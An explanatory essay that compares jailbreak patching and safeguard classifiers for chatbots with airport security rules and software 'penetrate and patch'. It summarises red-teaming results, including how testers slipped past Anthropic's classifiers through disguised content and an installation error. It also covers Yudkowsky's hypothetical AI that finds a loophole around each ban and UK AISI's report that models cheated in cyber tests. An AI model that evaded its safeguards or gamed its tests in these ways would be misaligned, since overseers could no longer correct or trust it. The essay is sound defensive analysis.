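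They then retrain either the chatbot or a safeguard classifier, a separate model that checks the chatbot's inputs or outputs and blocks prohibited content, on the variants mixed with harmless requests. Before releasing the patch, they test whether older jailbreaks still fail and whether the system still answers ordinary, harmless requests.

OpenAI described a similar routine in the GPT-5.6 system card, its report on the model's tests and safeguards. Staff reproduce each reported jailbreak, mitigate it and test again. The company also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used as much computing as one Nvidia A100 chip could do in more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years. For a later model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested whether jailbreaks from earlier rounds still worked and ran new automated attacks.

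### What a filter can learn from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Rapid Response* that published defences against jailbreaks perform poorly once attackers adapt, and that even some of the best failed within hours of release. They asked whether a developer could do better by reacting quickly to each new jailbreak than by trying to build a defence that never fails.

Their experiment used six known jailbreak methods and three chatbots. For each method, they gave a defence a few successful examples to learn from. They then measured how often new attacks succeeded, both those that used the same method and those that used an altered version the defence had never seen. The altered versions stood in for an attacker who modifies an old method after a patch.

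The researchers compared five defences, all of which used a language model to imitate the observed jailbreaks, with 1,000 attempts for each method. The best defence used these imitations to retrain a classifier that checks the user's input. With only one observed example of each method, it reduced the success rate of attacks using the same methods by a factor of more than 240, and that of the altered versions by a factor of more than 15.

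Without the imitations, about 12 per cent of all the test attacks got past the retrained classifier, compared with about 1.3 per cent when it had the full set. Another defence, in which a language model wrote text patterns to match the known attacks, also did well against attacks of the same kind but lost much more of its strength against the altered versions. Like the 2010 ban on large toner cartridges, a filter of that kind is too specific to the last attack.

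The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. The test probably understates the increase a little, because the researchers had trained the classifier on harmless requests from the same collection they used for the test, which they acknowledged may have helped.

The larger limitation is that the researchers chose the altered attacks in advance. Nobody studied the patched classifier and looked for a way past it, as an adaptive attacker would. The researchers warned that attackers who knew how the defence worked might design new methods around it. They also assumed the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. The experiment is good evidence that a patch can stop close variants of a known attack, but it provides little evidence about attackers who try something quite different or go unnoticed.

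### Blocking a subject instead of a method

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to build a more general defence. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a written list of permitted and prohibited subjects, called a constitution. For example, it allowed explanations of school chemistry but prohibited help with purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers used a language model to turn these rules into a large set of training examples, and added translations, paraphrases and known styles of jailbreak.

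They used the examples to train two classifiers, one that checks what the user writes and another that checks the chatbot's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through. The classifiers should block a prohibited answer however the attacker asks for it, but only on the subjects in the constitution, which in this case were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part, and the researchers estimated they spent 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. Participants had to get answers to ten prohibited questions. None of their 113 reports answered all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. When the answers had to be about as detailed as the unguarded model's, the best participant got answers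 to six questions across all of their reports.

The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, so no company could have sold it. Anthropic then built a more practical version to block help with chemical weapons. It refused 0.38 percentage points more conversations than the unguarded chatbot, or about one extra refusal in 260 conversations, and added 23.7 per cent to computing costs. It blocked more than 95 per cent of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent for the chatbot's own training. But the researchers had tested this version only with automated attacks, and not yet against people, as they had the prototype, which held up.

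Two findings from the human trial would be familiar to people who run covert tests at airports. The highest-scoring participants mostly exploited the way Anthropic graded answers rather than defeating the classifiers. One jailbreak that looked universal depended on an installation error that let the chatbot keep writing briefly after the classifier had raised an alarm. Airport screening fails in a similar way when a body scanner marks the right spot but the officer doesn't find the object.

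### Patching the classifiers

The classifiers soon needed patches too. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported that further testing at Anthropic had found two kinds of attack that worked against the original version. Both disguised harmful material so that it looked innocent to a classifier that saw only half of the conversation.

Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the question and the answer together. It was harder to fool but took 50 per cent more computation to run. To reduce the computation, Anthropic added a lighter first check on all traffic and sent only suspicious conversations to the exchange classifier. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula that uses numbers the chatbot already computes as it writes.

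The researchers paid people to attack each system. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the system to answer more than five of eight prohibited questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
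| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage check | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is impressive, although the figures compare each system with the older classifiers, not with the computation needed to run the chatbot. The security gains are less certain because there were so few jailbreaks. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average. If the attempts were independent, the chance of seeing one or none would still be about 12 per cent. The differences among the three newer systems could easily be due to luck, and the researchers also changed the questions and the bounties between rounds.

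The time each attack took also suggests an improvement. Participants found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions under the original design, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found one for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none for the final version in about 1,736 hours of attempts.

Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but outside experts did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. So when nobody finds a universal jailbreak in a trial, there may still be one that those testers couldn't find in the time they had.

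Even a successful jailbreak may leave the attacker with worse answers than the model normally gives. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two of the attacks on the original design affected Claude Opus 4's answers to difficult science questions. The model normally got 74.2 per cent right, but only 49 per cent under one attack and 32.3 per cent under the other. The makers of the 2010 cartridge bombs faced a similar trade-off. But the large gap between the two attacks suggests that a better attack might reduce accuracy less.

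### How many hours an expert needs

UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. Counting failures therefore can't distinguish a strong defence from a weak one, so the institute also measures how long its experts need to find one of these jailbreaks.

In one comparison, it tested whether jailbreaks could get two leading systems, released six months apart, to help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system's safeguards, using a jailbreak that was already public. The later system took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. This is real progress, but the comparison covers only two systems, in the subject that companies defend most heavily.

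Protection is much weaker for subjects other than biological misuse. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI said that his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. The institute also found that security varied widely between companies. More capable models were not noticeably harder to jailbreak, and the institute concluded that security depended mostly on how much effort a company had put into it.

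The results from 2026 concern cyberattacks, where safeguards have become more important as models have grown more capable. The Decoder reported that UK AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version. UK AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, according to the security firm Penligent's summary of the system card. OpenAI patched the ones it learned about, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

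OpenAI said that "no single safeguard is sufficient against determined or adaptive misuse", according to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-5.6*. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI combined the model's own refusals with classifiers and later checks for abuse. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

That reduces the failures from 41 per cent to 8.5 per cent. But an attacker who tried eight different jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, would still have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The other layers might then stop him, and real attempts are unlikely to be independent. The company also measured the improvement on its own set of tests, which cannot include methods that nobody has invented yet.

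### When the AI does the searching

In all of these tests, a person attacks and the AI model is the tool. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI safety researchers, described a different problem, in which the AI system itself finds a way around each patch. He called this the nearest unblocked strategy.

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, uses as its main example an imaginary AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it works out that giving people heroin would score higher. The programmers add a penalty for heroin, and the AI turns to cocaine. They penalise every listed drug, and it plans to invent a new one. They ban it from drugging people at all, and it plans to pay humans to do it.

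Suppose that in round *i* the AI chooses the option with the highest score under a function *U*ᵢ. The programmers dislike its choice, so they add a penalty *P*ᵢ, which is a large negative number for the options they want to ban and zero for everything else. The new function is *U*ᵢ₊₁ = *U*ᵢ + *P*ᵢ. The penalty lowers the scores of the banned options without changing what made them score well, so similar options outside the ban keep their high scores.

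Suppose heroin scores 90, an unlisted drug scores 88 and telling jokes scores 20. A penalty of 100 lowers heroin's score to minus 10, so the AI switches to the unlisted drug rather than to jokes. If it hasn't yet thought of the unlisted drug, it goes back to telling jokes, and the patch appears to have worked. The problem returns only when the AI becomes more capable and considers more options.

An AI will replace a banned action with a disguised equivalent only if three conditions hold. First, the AI must choose actions by searching for those that best achieve a goal. Second, there must be too many possible actions for the programmers to check them all. Noughts and crosses has only nine squares, so they could ban the centre and be sure that no other square was a disguised equivalent. Third, the programmers must be unable to state exactly what they want, because otherwise they could make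 that the goal and would not need patches.

Yudkowsky prefers to let the AI choose only from approved kinds of action, instead of banning bad ones as they appear. Britain tried something similar in August 2006, when it allowed only a few listed items in the cabin, which caused heavy disruption. Limiting an AI system to approved actions could also make it less useful.

Paul, a commenter on the entry, agreed with much of the reasoning but doubted that developers were likely to make the mistake it described. He thought that a system built to maximise an explicit goal, with exceptions added as needed, would fail for many other reasons too, and that reasonable developers would not build one. Yudkowsky expected advanced AI systems to end up searching for the best option in some form, even if their designers had not intended it.

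Studies of jailbreaks can't settle this disagreement because they measure what human attackers do. A July 2026 entry on UK AISI's research page comes closer, stating that the institute had found cheating in all of its tests of AI models' cyber abilities. Models evidently sometimes reach a goal by a route their testers did not intend, but that isn't yet evidence that a model blocked from one such route will take the most similar one left.

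The two problems also need different defences. Against a human attacker, a developer can put a classifier between the person and the model or close the person's account. If the model is doing the searching, it can also search for a way around the classifier, and there is no outsider to ban. The closest airport parallel is an insider, such as the workers in Mogadishu who handed over a laptop bomb beyond the checkpoint. The comparison below covers only human attackers.

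### Cheap attempts and quick feedback

The people who attacked Anthropic's original classifiers made about 53,000 attempts for each high-risk jailbreak they found. No terrorist group could try to carry a bomb through a checkpoint 53,000 times. A checkpoint that missed one bomb in 53,000 would be close to perfect, but a chatbot filter with the same miss rate will eventually let a persistent attacker through, especially if software automates the attempts.

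An attacker whose jailbreak fails also loses only a few seconds, rather than facing a life sentence. Schneier objected that the liquid limits carried no penalty for failure, and his objection applies with more force to chatbots. Developers can increase the penalty by closing accounts or, as OpenAI does with Astra, by making the model refuse more for users flagged as high-risk. These measures help only as long as the attacker can't easily open a new account.

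Jailbreakers also learn more from each failure than bombers do. A chatbot answers within seconds, so they can change one detail of a prompt and see whether it matters. The group behind the underwear bomb could not retry its attack as quickly or safely.

However, a novice who gets detailed weapon instructions from a chatbot may be unable to tell whether they are correct. Sharma and colleagues told their participants which answers had met the standard, which is more feedback than a real attacker would normally get. Attackers have better feedback in cyberattacks, because they can often run the code to see whether it works.

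### How fast and how far a patch spreads

A company that runs its model on its own servers can update it for every user at once. Airports can also apply a new rule within hours if it needs no new equipment, but a rule that depends on new scanners can take years. Anthropic, by comparison, published its first classifiers in January 2025 and by the end of that year was testing a version on real traffic that needed much less computing power.

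AI developers can also test a patch much more thoroughly than airports can test a screening rule. Cunningham and colleagues compared different classifiers on about 7,000 saved conversations from earlier attacks, whereas an airport can't replay past bombing attempts against a new rule. They also ran the final version on a month of ordinary traffic. It only recorded what it would have blocked, so they could count the refusals without inconveniencing anyone.

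But faster patching doesn't remove the risk that the installed system differs from the tested one. The TSA had this problem with its puffers, and Anthropic's installation error and GPT-5.5's configuration problem were failures of the same kind.

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run the model. UK AISI pointed out that the developer can't patch the downloaded copies, and that users can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests and switch off any classifiers. A checkpoint rule leaves a similar gap when it covers only some airports, as the American laptop ban did.

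If one chatbot refuses a prohibited request, an attacker can easily switch to another company's model or download an open one. Protecting the best-defended models may still be worthwhile because they are often the most capable. UK AISI also argued that delaying misuse gives governments and other defenders time to prepare. It is unknown how many attackers have switched models after a refusal.

### How much harm one success does

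Most jailbreaks do little harm. A person may get a chatbot to insult him or to repeat something he could have found in a library. A bomb on an airliner can kill hundreds of people within seconds, so an airport can't accept successful attacks as a way to learn, but an AI developer usually can.

Peng and colleagues' approach of reacting quickly works best when an attacker needs a long series of conversations to do damage, because the developer then has time to notice. A patch can't take back instructions that somebody has already copied, and Peng and colleagues wrote that quick reactions alone may not be enough if a single answer could cause great harm.

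Sharma and colleagues tried to estimate how much protection an imperfect filter gives against a long technical project. They treated the project as a series of separate steps and, based on their best participant's results, assumed a 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer at each one. With ten steps, the chance of a detailed answer at every step would be about 0.6 per cent. The researchers called the model illustrative, and its weakest assumption is that the steps are independent. A universal jailbreak that works for the first step will probably work for the rest, so the researchers concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks.

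A jailbreak is also easy to copy. An attacker uses a bomb once, and the next group has to build its own and find somebody to carry it. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, anyone can paste it into a chatbot until the developer patches it. The 10-minute success in UK AISI's comparison came from a jailbreak that was already public, so quick patching can help even if it stops only people who copy others' jailbreaks.

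The most serious jailbreaks are more like the airport problem. A jailbroken model that can carry out a long cyberattack does part of the attacker's work, and a patch released the next morning may come too late. Developers, like airports, need defences that stop the first attempt to get help with such an attack or with biological weapons.

### What innocent users pay

Every airline passenger loses some time, belongings or privacy to a checkpoint rule, whereas most chatbot users never notice a classifier. Anthropic's final version would have refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary requests.

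Even a classifier that refuses very few requests may mostly refuse innocent people. Suppose that ten requests in every million are dangerous. A classifier that refuses 0.05 per cent of all requests would block 500 in every million. If it caught all ten dangerous ones, the other 490 refusals, or 98 per cent, would still be mistakes. Airport bag searches have the same problem, because attackers are so rare among the people checked.

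Sharma and colleagues found that their practical classifier increased refusals more for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic. In the later study, the linear probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did. Chemists and biologists are therefore more likely to have harmless requests flagged or refused, much as passengers with turbans or wigs got more false alarms from the body scanners.

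Developers can reduce false alarms without waiting for new machines by adding more harmless examples to the training data or changing the score at which the classifier blocks a request. OpenAI said that Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones. If independent tests confirm that, users got better protection without more refusals. Airports have sometimes improved screening without burdening passengers more, but only after buying equipment such as CT scanners.

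## Does patching against an adaptive attacker ever end?

Schneier (2012), in *Economist Debates*, described the history of airport security as a game in which attackers changed methods after each new rule. Officers screened for guns and bombs, so the hijackers of 11 September 2001 used box cutters. Officers confiscated box cutters, so the next attacker hid explosives in his shoes. Later attackers tried liquids, then explosives hidden in underwear, then a bomb in a printer cartridge. Schneier called it a stupid game and wanted governments to stop playing.

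The events did happen in that order, but that doesn't prove the next patch will fail too. The claim that patching never ends depends on four premises.

1. *Attackers can see the rule.* They know which method it blocks and can plan around it.
2. *Other methods are about as good.* Attackers lose little by switching.
3. *Each rule blocks only one method.* The alternatives stay open.
4. *Defenders learn of a method only when somebody tries it.* They are therefore always one attack behind.

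If all four are true, each rule sends attackers to another method that works almost as well, and defenders find out about it too late. The cycle would still stop if attackers ran out of methods, so the argument holds only if there are also very many methods.

### Testing the premises

Attackers can usually see the rule, because an airport has to tell passengers what they may not bring. Schneier's *Details on the UK Liquid Terrorist Plot* reports that an official told ABC News the experts who examined the London liquid plot were "stunned" by how far the suspects had "gamed the system". Other defences are harder to study. An attacker can't easily find out what a scanner's software will miss, and in 2012 al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula did not know that the man carrying its new bomb was an informant.

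The premise that other methods of attack are about as good is much weaker, and Schneier himself supplied some of the evidence against it. He argued that ordinary screening for obvious bombs had forced the Detroit bomber, Abdulmutallab, to use an unreliable device, which failed and gave passengers time to notice him. He said the shoe bomber failed for the same reason. Both men got past the checkpoint, but only with a worse weapon. The London plot is the best evidence for the premise. Officials concluded that without the tip to the British police, the suspects could probably have smuggled their materials on board, though it was less certain that they had the skill to use them.

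Some rules block far more than others. The rule on toner cartridges blocks a single product, while the use of body scanners blocks almost any object under clothes.

Defenders often know about an attack method long before they make a rule against it. They also look for new methods themselves, so the cycle of patching can continue without any terrorists. In Schneier's 2007 *Interview with Kip Hawley*, Hawley said that the TSA's own testers used inside knowledge to look for ways to beat the checkpoint. He said they repeated each successful attack until they knew what to fix, then started on another, "forever".

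More accurately, defenders often wait for a public attack before they act. Schneier thought this was because officials face harsh criticism if a famous method works a second time, and much less if attackers use one that few people have heard of. About two and a half years before Abdulmutallab boarded his flight, Schneier asked Hawley why the Russian bombings of 2004 didn't count as an active threat when shoe bombs did, and pointed out that a metal detector would not find plastic explosive strapped to a passenger's legs. Hawley answered that the agency's strategy already assumed that terrorists would adapt.

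The table gives the answers to the four questions for seven airport rules, with Anthropic's chatbot filters added for comparison.

| Rule | Was the method known? | How narrow was the rule? | What did attackers do next? | Was it lifted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal detectors for all, 1973 | Yes, since 1961 | Any metal weapon | Far fewer hijackings, probably more hostage-taking on the ground | No |
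| Invasive pat-down, 2004 | Yes, from an official warning a month before the attack | Anything under clothes on the torso | No clear response | Softened within months after complaints |
| Liquid limits, 2006 | Yes, since 1987 | Liquids and gels, whatever the formula | Hid a solid explosive in underwear, 2009 | At some airports with new scanners, but not in the US |
| Body scanners, 2010 | Yes, since 2004 | Any object under clothes | Sent cargo bombs in 2010, returned to underwear in 2012 | No, though the X-ray models went in 2013 |
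| Cartridge limits, 2010 | The gaps in cargo screening were | One product | Returned to underwear, 2012 | Unclear; Britain first set a limit of one month |
| Laptop bans, 2017 | Yes, bombs in electronics since 1988 | Large devices on certain routes | No clear response | Within about four months in the US, after stricter checks |
| Powder checks, 2017 and 2018 | Yes | Large amounts of powder | No clear response | There was no outright ban to lift |
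| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | Yes, from earlier jailbreaks | Whole subjects, such as chemical weapons | Testers found new disguises | Newer versions replaced them |

The column on what attackers did next records only the order of events, not what caused them.

### A model with three methods

A small model with invented numbers helps show when a patch is worthwhile. Suppose an attacker can choose among three methods. Method A succeeds 50 per cent of the time, B 45 per cent and C 20 per cent. A new checkpoint rule cuts A's success rate to 5 per cent and leaves the others unchanged.

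An attacker who keeps using A now succeeds 5 per cent of the time, while one who switches to B succeeds 45 per cent. If half of all attackers switch, the average success rate is 25 per cent.

| Defence | A | B | C | Attacker who stays with A | Attacker who picks the best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Rule against A | 5% | 45% | 20% | 5% | 45% |
| Rules against A and B | 5% | 5% | 20% | 5% | 20% |
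| General measure that halves all three | 25% | 22.5% | 10% | 25% | 25% |

Against an attacker who switches freely, the first rule lowers the chance of success by only five points, the gap between the best method and the next best. A test of the rule against method A alone would make it look excellent, because A now fails 19 times out of 20. Adding the rule against B lowers the attacker's chance of success by another 25 points, because the only method left is much worse. A patch that achieves little alone can help a lot once defenders have also blocked the closest alternative.

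The general measure leaves every attacker with a 25 per cent chance of success, whether he switches or not. The rule against A leaves a 5 per cent chance to those who stay with A and a 45 per cent chance to those who switch, so it is the better choice only if fewer than half switch. The same rule could work well against impulsive hijackers and poorly against an organised group with a bomb-maker.

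Switching also has drawbacks. A group that changes method may need new materials, more time and another round of tests, during which the police may find it. Suppose the attacker considers all this as bad as losing 15 points of his chance of success. Method B is then worth only 30 to him. He will still switch, because A is worth only 5, but he is worse off than in the table. If he considered switching as bad as losing more than 40 points, he would do better to stay with A.

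Hawley wrote in the *Economist* debate that changing methods cost al-Qaeda very little, while defenders had to spend heavily to block each new one. That seems right in terms of money, if the $4,200 claimed for the cartridge bombs is even roughly accurate. But hiding the bombs in cartridges may also have made them harder to set off.

Small improvements can also add up to deterrence in the model. If a group won't risk its people for less than a 30 per cent chance of success, the rule against A doesn't deter it, because B still has a 45 per cent chance of succeeding. Adding the rule against B does deter it, and so does the general measure.

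The advantage of a broad measure is clearest when defenders have overlooked a method. Suppose a fourth method, D, works 48 per cent of the time and nobody in government has thought of it. The two specific rules leave the attacker with a 48 per cent chance of success, while a measure that halves every method's success rate leaves him with 25 per cent. This assumes that the broad measure works against unforeseen methods, which is hard to test.

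### Penetrate and patch

Computer security experts were having this argument decades before airports made passengers take off their shoes. In the 1970s the US Air Force had groups of experts, called tiger teams, try to break into its computers so that the makers could fix the flaws. Critics called this approach "penetrate and patch". Its problems have been known at least since James P. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the Air Force.

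Roger Schell, an Air Force officer who had served on the teams, gave the classic criticism in *Computer Security* (1979). In every test he took part in, he wrote, the team found serious weaknesses within hours or days. One organisation that handled intelligence data put substantial effort into fixing its system, but the team easily got around the fixes. Honeywell, a computer maker, corrected every flaw the team had reported in the Multics system, but the team broke in again through a new flaw that the corrections had created.

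Schell gave three explanations. New testers tended to find new holes even after earlier teams had found all they could. The flaws came from oversights in a difficult design rather than stupidity, so the people writing the fixes were likely to make similar mistakes. And the designer had to find every hole, because an enemy needed only one.

He worried even more about the day a tiger team failed to get in, because people would take its failure as proof that the computer was safe. Another team might still succeed, as happened with one of Anthropic's classifier systems.

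His alternative was a security kernel, a small piece of software and hardware that controls all access to information. Its designers start from an exact mathematical statement of who may see what, and prove that the design never breaks those rules. Every other program has to go through the kernel, so a flaw elsewhere can't expose secrets. An evaluator only has to check that the kernel matches the mathematics, not imagine every possible attack. This is a very strong general measure, because it should also stop attacks that its designers never thought of.

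The proof covers only what the mathematics describes, however, and someone still has to build the kernel correctly. The Air Force had ended its programme by the time Schell wrote, with about $10 million of work left to do. On a panel in 2013, he said that the techniques of the 1980s had produced bug-free software. Another speaker on the panel replied in a Cryptosmith post, *The “Bug-Free Software” fallacy* (2013), that such software was merely too hard to patch. Its owners kept it safe with physical security and careful procedures.

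Commercial companies had meanwhile adopted the tiger-team approach. They usually tested a product's security after releasing it, then patched whatever the testers had exploited. In *Testing for security during development*, McGraw (1998) argued that companies should instead analyse security-critical code while writing it, using existing methods from software safety.

### One attacker against a million bugs

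In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson quantified the attacker's advantage with a hypothetical program that has a million bugs. Each bug is so obscure that a tester would need a billion hours, on average, to find it. But with a million bugs, a tester would find any one of them about once every thousand hours of testing.

The attacker has a day job and tests for 1,000 hours a year, so he finds about one bug. The defender has a large staff and tests for 10 million hours, which should turn up about 10,000 bugs, or 1 per cent of the total. Although the defender has tested for 10,000 times as long, there is still a 99 per cent chance that he has missed the attacker's bug.

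Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and 10 per cent instead, both ten times too high given his starting numbers. The correction strengthens his point. After ten years at the same rate, the defender would have found roughly a tenth of the bugs, and the attacker would have found about ten bugs, most of them still unpatched.

Anderson considered three ways out of this problem. First, only 1 per cent of the bugs might affect security. The attacker would then need the spare time of about 100 people instead of one, which helps the defender, but not much. Second, a single fix might remove a large group of bugs. If half of the dangerous ones were stack overflows, for example, a new compiler (the tool that turns source code into a working program) might remove them all. Third, designers could make the security-critical part small enough that all its bugs could be found, as Schell had proposed. Anderson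 doubted that software companies would do this soon, because it would make it harder for others to write applications for their products.

Airports can sometimes make a fix like the new compiler. A size limit on liquids, for example, works against many explosive formulas at once. But the rest of Anderson's arithmetic doesn't transfer easily, because it depends on a huge number of flaws that are all equally useful to the attacker. There are a limited number of ways to get a bomb onto an aircraft, such as on a passenger, in a bag, in cargo or through an employee. Each has many variations, but they are not equally useful.

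### Do the flaws ever run out?

If each patch removes one flaw from a fixed supply, flaws should become harder to find over time. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla looked for this effect in records of software flaws. He studied individual releases because new versions introduce new flaws.

He compared the records with a standard model of software reliability, in which the expected rate of discovery is *N* × *b* × e^(−*bt*). *N* is the number of flaws at the start, *b* measures how quickly people find them, and *t* is time. If a program had 100 flaws and *b* was 0.5 a year, people would find them at a rate of 50 a year at first and about 18 a year after two years. If the rate stays flat instead, the supply of flaws is effectively endless.

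Rescorla could not rule out that the rate of finding flaws stayed flat over time. So nobody had shown that finding and patching flaws was making software much safer, though this doesn't prove that flaws never run out.

He also pointed out that publishing a flaw can do harm. Attackers learn about it on the same day as everyone else, and many computers remain unpatched for months. If the researcher had kept quiet, perhaps nobody else would ever have found it. In Rescorla's simplified model, disclosure pays only if

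*p* × (*C*ₚᵣᵢᵥ + *C*ₚᵤ_b) > *C*ₚᵤ_b,

where *p* is the chance that an attacker would find the flaw independently, *C*ₚᵣᵢᵥ is the damage from secret use before the public learns of it, and *C*ₚᵤ_b is the damage afterwards. If secret use would cost $2 million and public use $10 million, disclosure pays only if *p* is more than 10/12, or about 83 per cent.

The paper drew immediate objections. In *RE*, a post to a security mailing list, Whelan (2004) compared patching to bailing out a leaking ship. The water level may not fall, but the crew would be foolish to stop. This argument works well for products that keep getting new code, but less well for the single releases Rescorla studied, which gain no new flaws.

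Thor Lancelot Simon, on another mailing list, said that in his experience different people tended to find the same bugs. If so, attackers would probably have found the same flaws anyway, and patching them is more useful than Rescorla's argument implies. This overlap would also weaken Ross Anderson's arithmetic, in which the two sides search at random. In his reply on the list, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla (2004) called this an open question that needed more study.

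Better evidence of depletion came from OpenBSD, an operating system. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) examined seven and a half years of its history, covering 15 versions. Of the code in the latest version, 61 per cent had been there, unchanged, since the start of that period. Of all the flaws reported during the period, 62 per cent had also been there from the start. The paper found strong statistical evidence that reports were declining, though slowly. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) had predicted an earlier and faster decline, and Ozment later added a note telling readers to use the new results.

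Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser. Both became more secure with time, but today's programmers were not necessarily writing safer code than their predecessors. A fall in reported flaws could also mean that fewer people are looking for them. Still, these studies are good evidence that patching can slowly deplete the flaws in old code, although new code keeps adding more.

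This suggests that an AI company has a harder job than an airport in one respect. The company replaces its models often, so much of what it has to protect is new. An airport's passengers, bags and aircraft change far more slowly.

### Schneier and Hawley on airports

Schneier mainly objected that specific rules work only if officials guess both the method and the target. He counted hundreds of possible tactics and millions of possible targets. He argued that a rule achieves very little if it merely moves a bombing from an aircraft to a shopping mall. He wanted to return passenger screening to its level before September 2001, add checks on hold luggage and airport workers, and spend the savings on intelligence, investigation and emergency response.

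Hawley replied in 2007 that officials can't leave a known, working method open, and that it would be "stupid" not to block methods the TSA believed terrorists were still using. The model partly supports him. Leaving A open gives a 50 per cent chance of success even to someone who has only read about it in a newspaper. A patch stops these imitators, even if it does little against a skilled group. The argument is much less convincing for a rule that has been in force for decades, unless someone keeps checking that the threat is still there.

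Schneier also conceded that aircraft need special protection because they are a favourite target and a national symbol, and because a small bomb can kill everyone on board. If attackers strongly prefer aircraft, the millions of other targets matter less. Forcing attackers to choose a target on the ground could save lives, though it wouldn't make the country safe.

Both men used weak statistics. Hawley cited six billion safe passenger arrivals since September 2001 as evidence that security was working. Schneier answered that plots were so rare that most of those flights would have been safe anyway. But he had opened the debate by saying that the TSA had not caught a single terrorist in ten years, a claim with the same weakness. If terrorists hardly ever come to a checkpoint, even an excellent checkpoint will catch very few.

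Schneier's figures on the harm from screening were more troubling for Hawley. He put the extra wait at 19.5 minutes per passenger in 2004, the economic loss at $10 billion a year, and the extra road deaths among Americans who drove instead of flying at 500 a year. Over a decade that would be 5,000 deaths, more than the attacks of 2001 caused. He did not explain in the debate how these numbers were calculated. They also cover the whole new screening system, so they can't show whether any one rule was worthwhile.

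Readers overwhelmingly agreed with Schneier, according to a note from *The Economist* that Forno (2012) reposted in *Schneier-v-Hawley on TSA (Economist debate)*. The vote is good evidence that these readers disliked the checkpoint, but not that it failed to stop attacks.

Within weeks Hawley had published an essay calling the system he used to run "hopelessly bureaucratic", which Government Executive covered in *Blast From a Past TSA Chief* (2012). He argued that terrorists planned around the gaps in regulations and could learn exactly what not to bring from a list of banned items. He wanted to ban only obvious weapons of mass killing, give officers more discretion and make the checks less predictable. The security writer Richard Forno, introducing *Former TSA chief op-ed is surprisingly honest* (2012), agreed with most of the essay but noted that Hawley had a book to sell.

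Hawley blamed politics for some of the rules he had kept. Congress had banned cigarette lighters, and he thought the public was too emotional about knives for them to be allowed back, even though locked cockpit doors had made them much less dangerous. Schneier agreed that no politician gains anything by repealing such a rule.

They still disagreed about unpredictable checks. Schneier thought such checks would slow the queues and that terrorists would prepare for every possible one. He was probably right about the queues, but having to prepare for every check is a real burden on an attacker.

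By 2012, both men wanted fewer rules about particular objects. They still disagreed about how much security a checkpoint adds beyond a basic search for guns and bombs. The answer depends on how bad the attackers' remaining options are, and governments know more about that than the public does.

### How good are the general measures?

The strongest case is for locked cockpit doors, which don't delay passengers. Schneier named only two things that had made flying safer since 2001, the doors and passengers' willingness to fight back. That willingness helped to stop Abdulmutallab.

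But a cockpit door is a general defense only against people who want to take over the aircraft, and it does nothing to stop a bomb. It can also protect an attacker who is already in the cockpit. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

Behaviour detection shows that a broad measure is not necessarily a good one. TSA officers watched passengers for signs of hostile intent, including tiny facial movements. Hawley told Schneier in 2007 that the programme had led to more than 150 arrests and might be the agency's most effective layer. Schneier usually disagreed with Hawley, but he agreed on this and called it the most promising of the new measures.

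Most of the people the TSA's behaviour detection programme picked out had false documents, and the successes the agency publicised included a murder suspect and a bank robber. That doesn't show that officers could recognise a terrorist. GAO later found little evidence that behavioural signs could identify passengers who were a danger to aviation. Any such method would also produce many false alarms. American airports were screening about two million people a day, so wrongly picking out only one in a thousand would mean stopping 2,000 innocent passengers every day.

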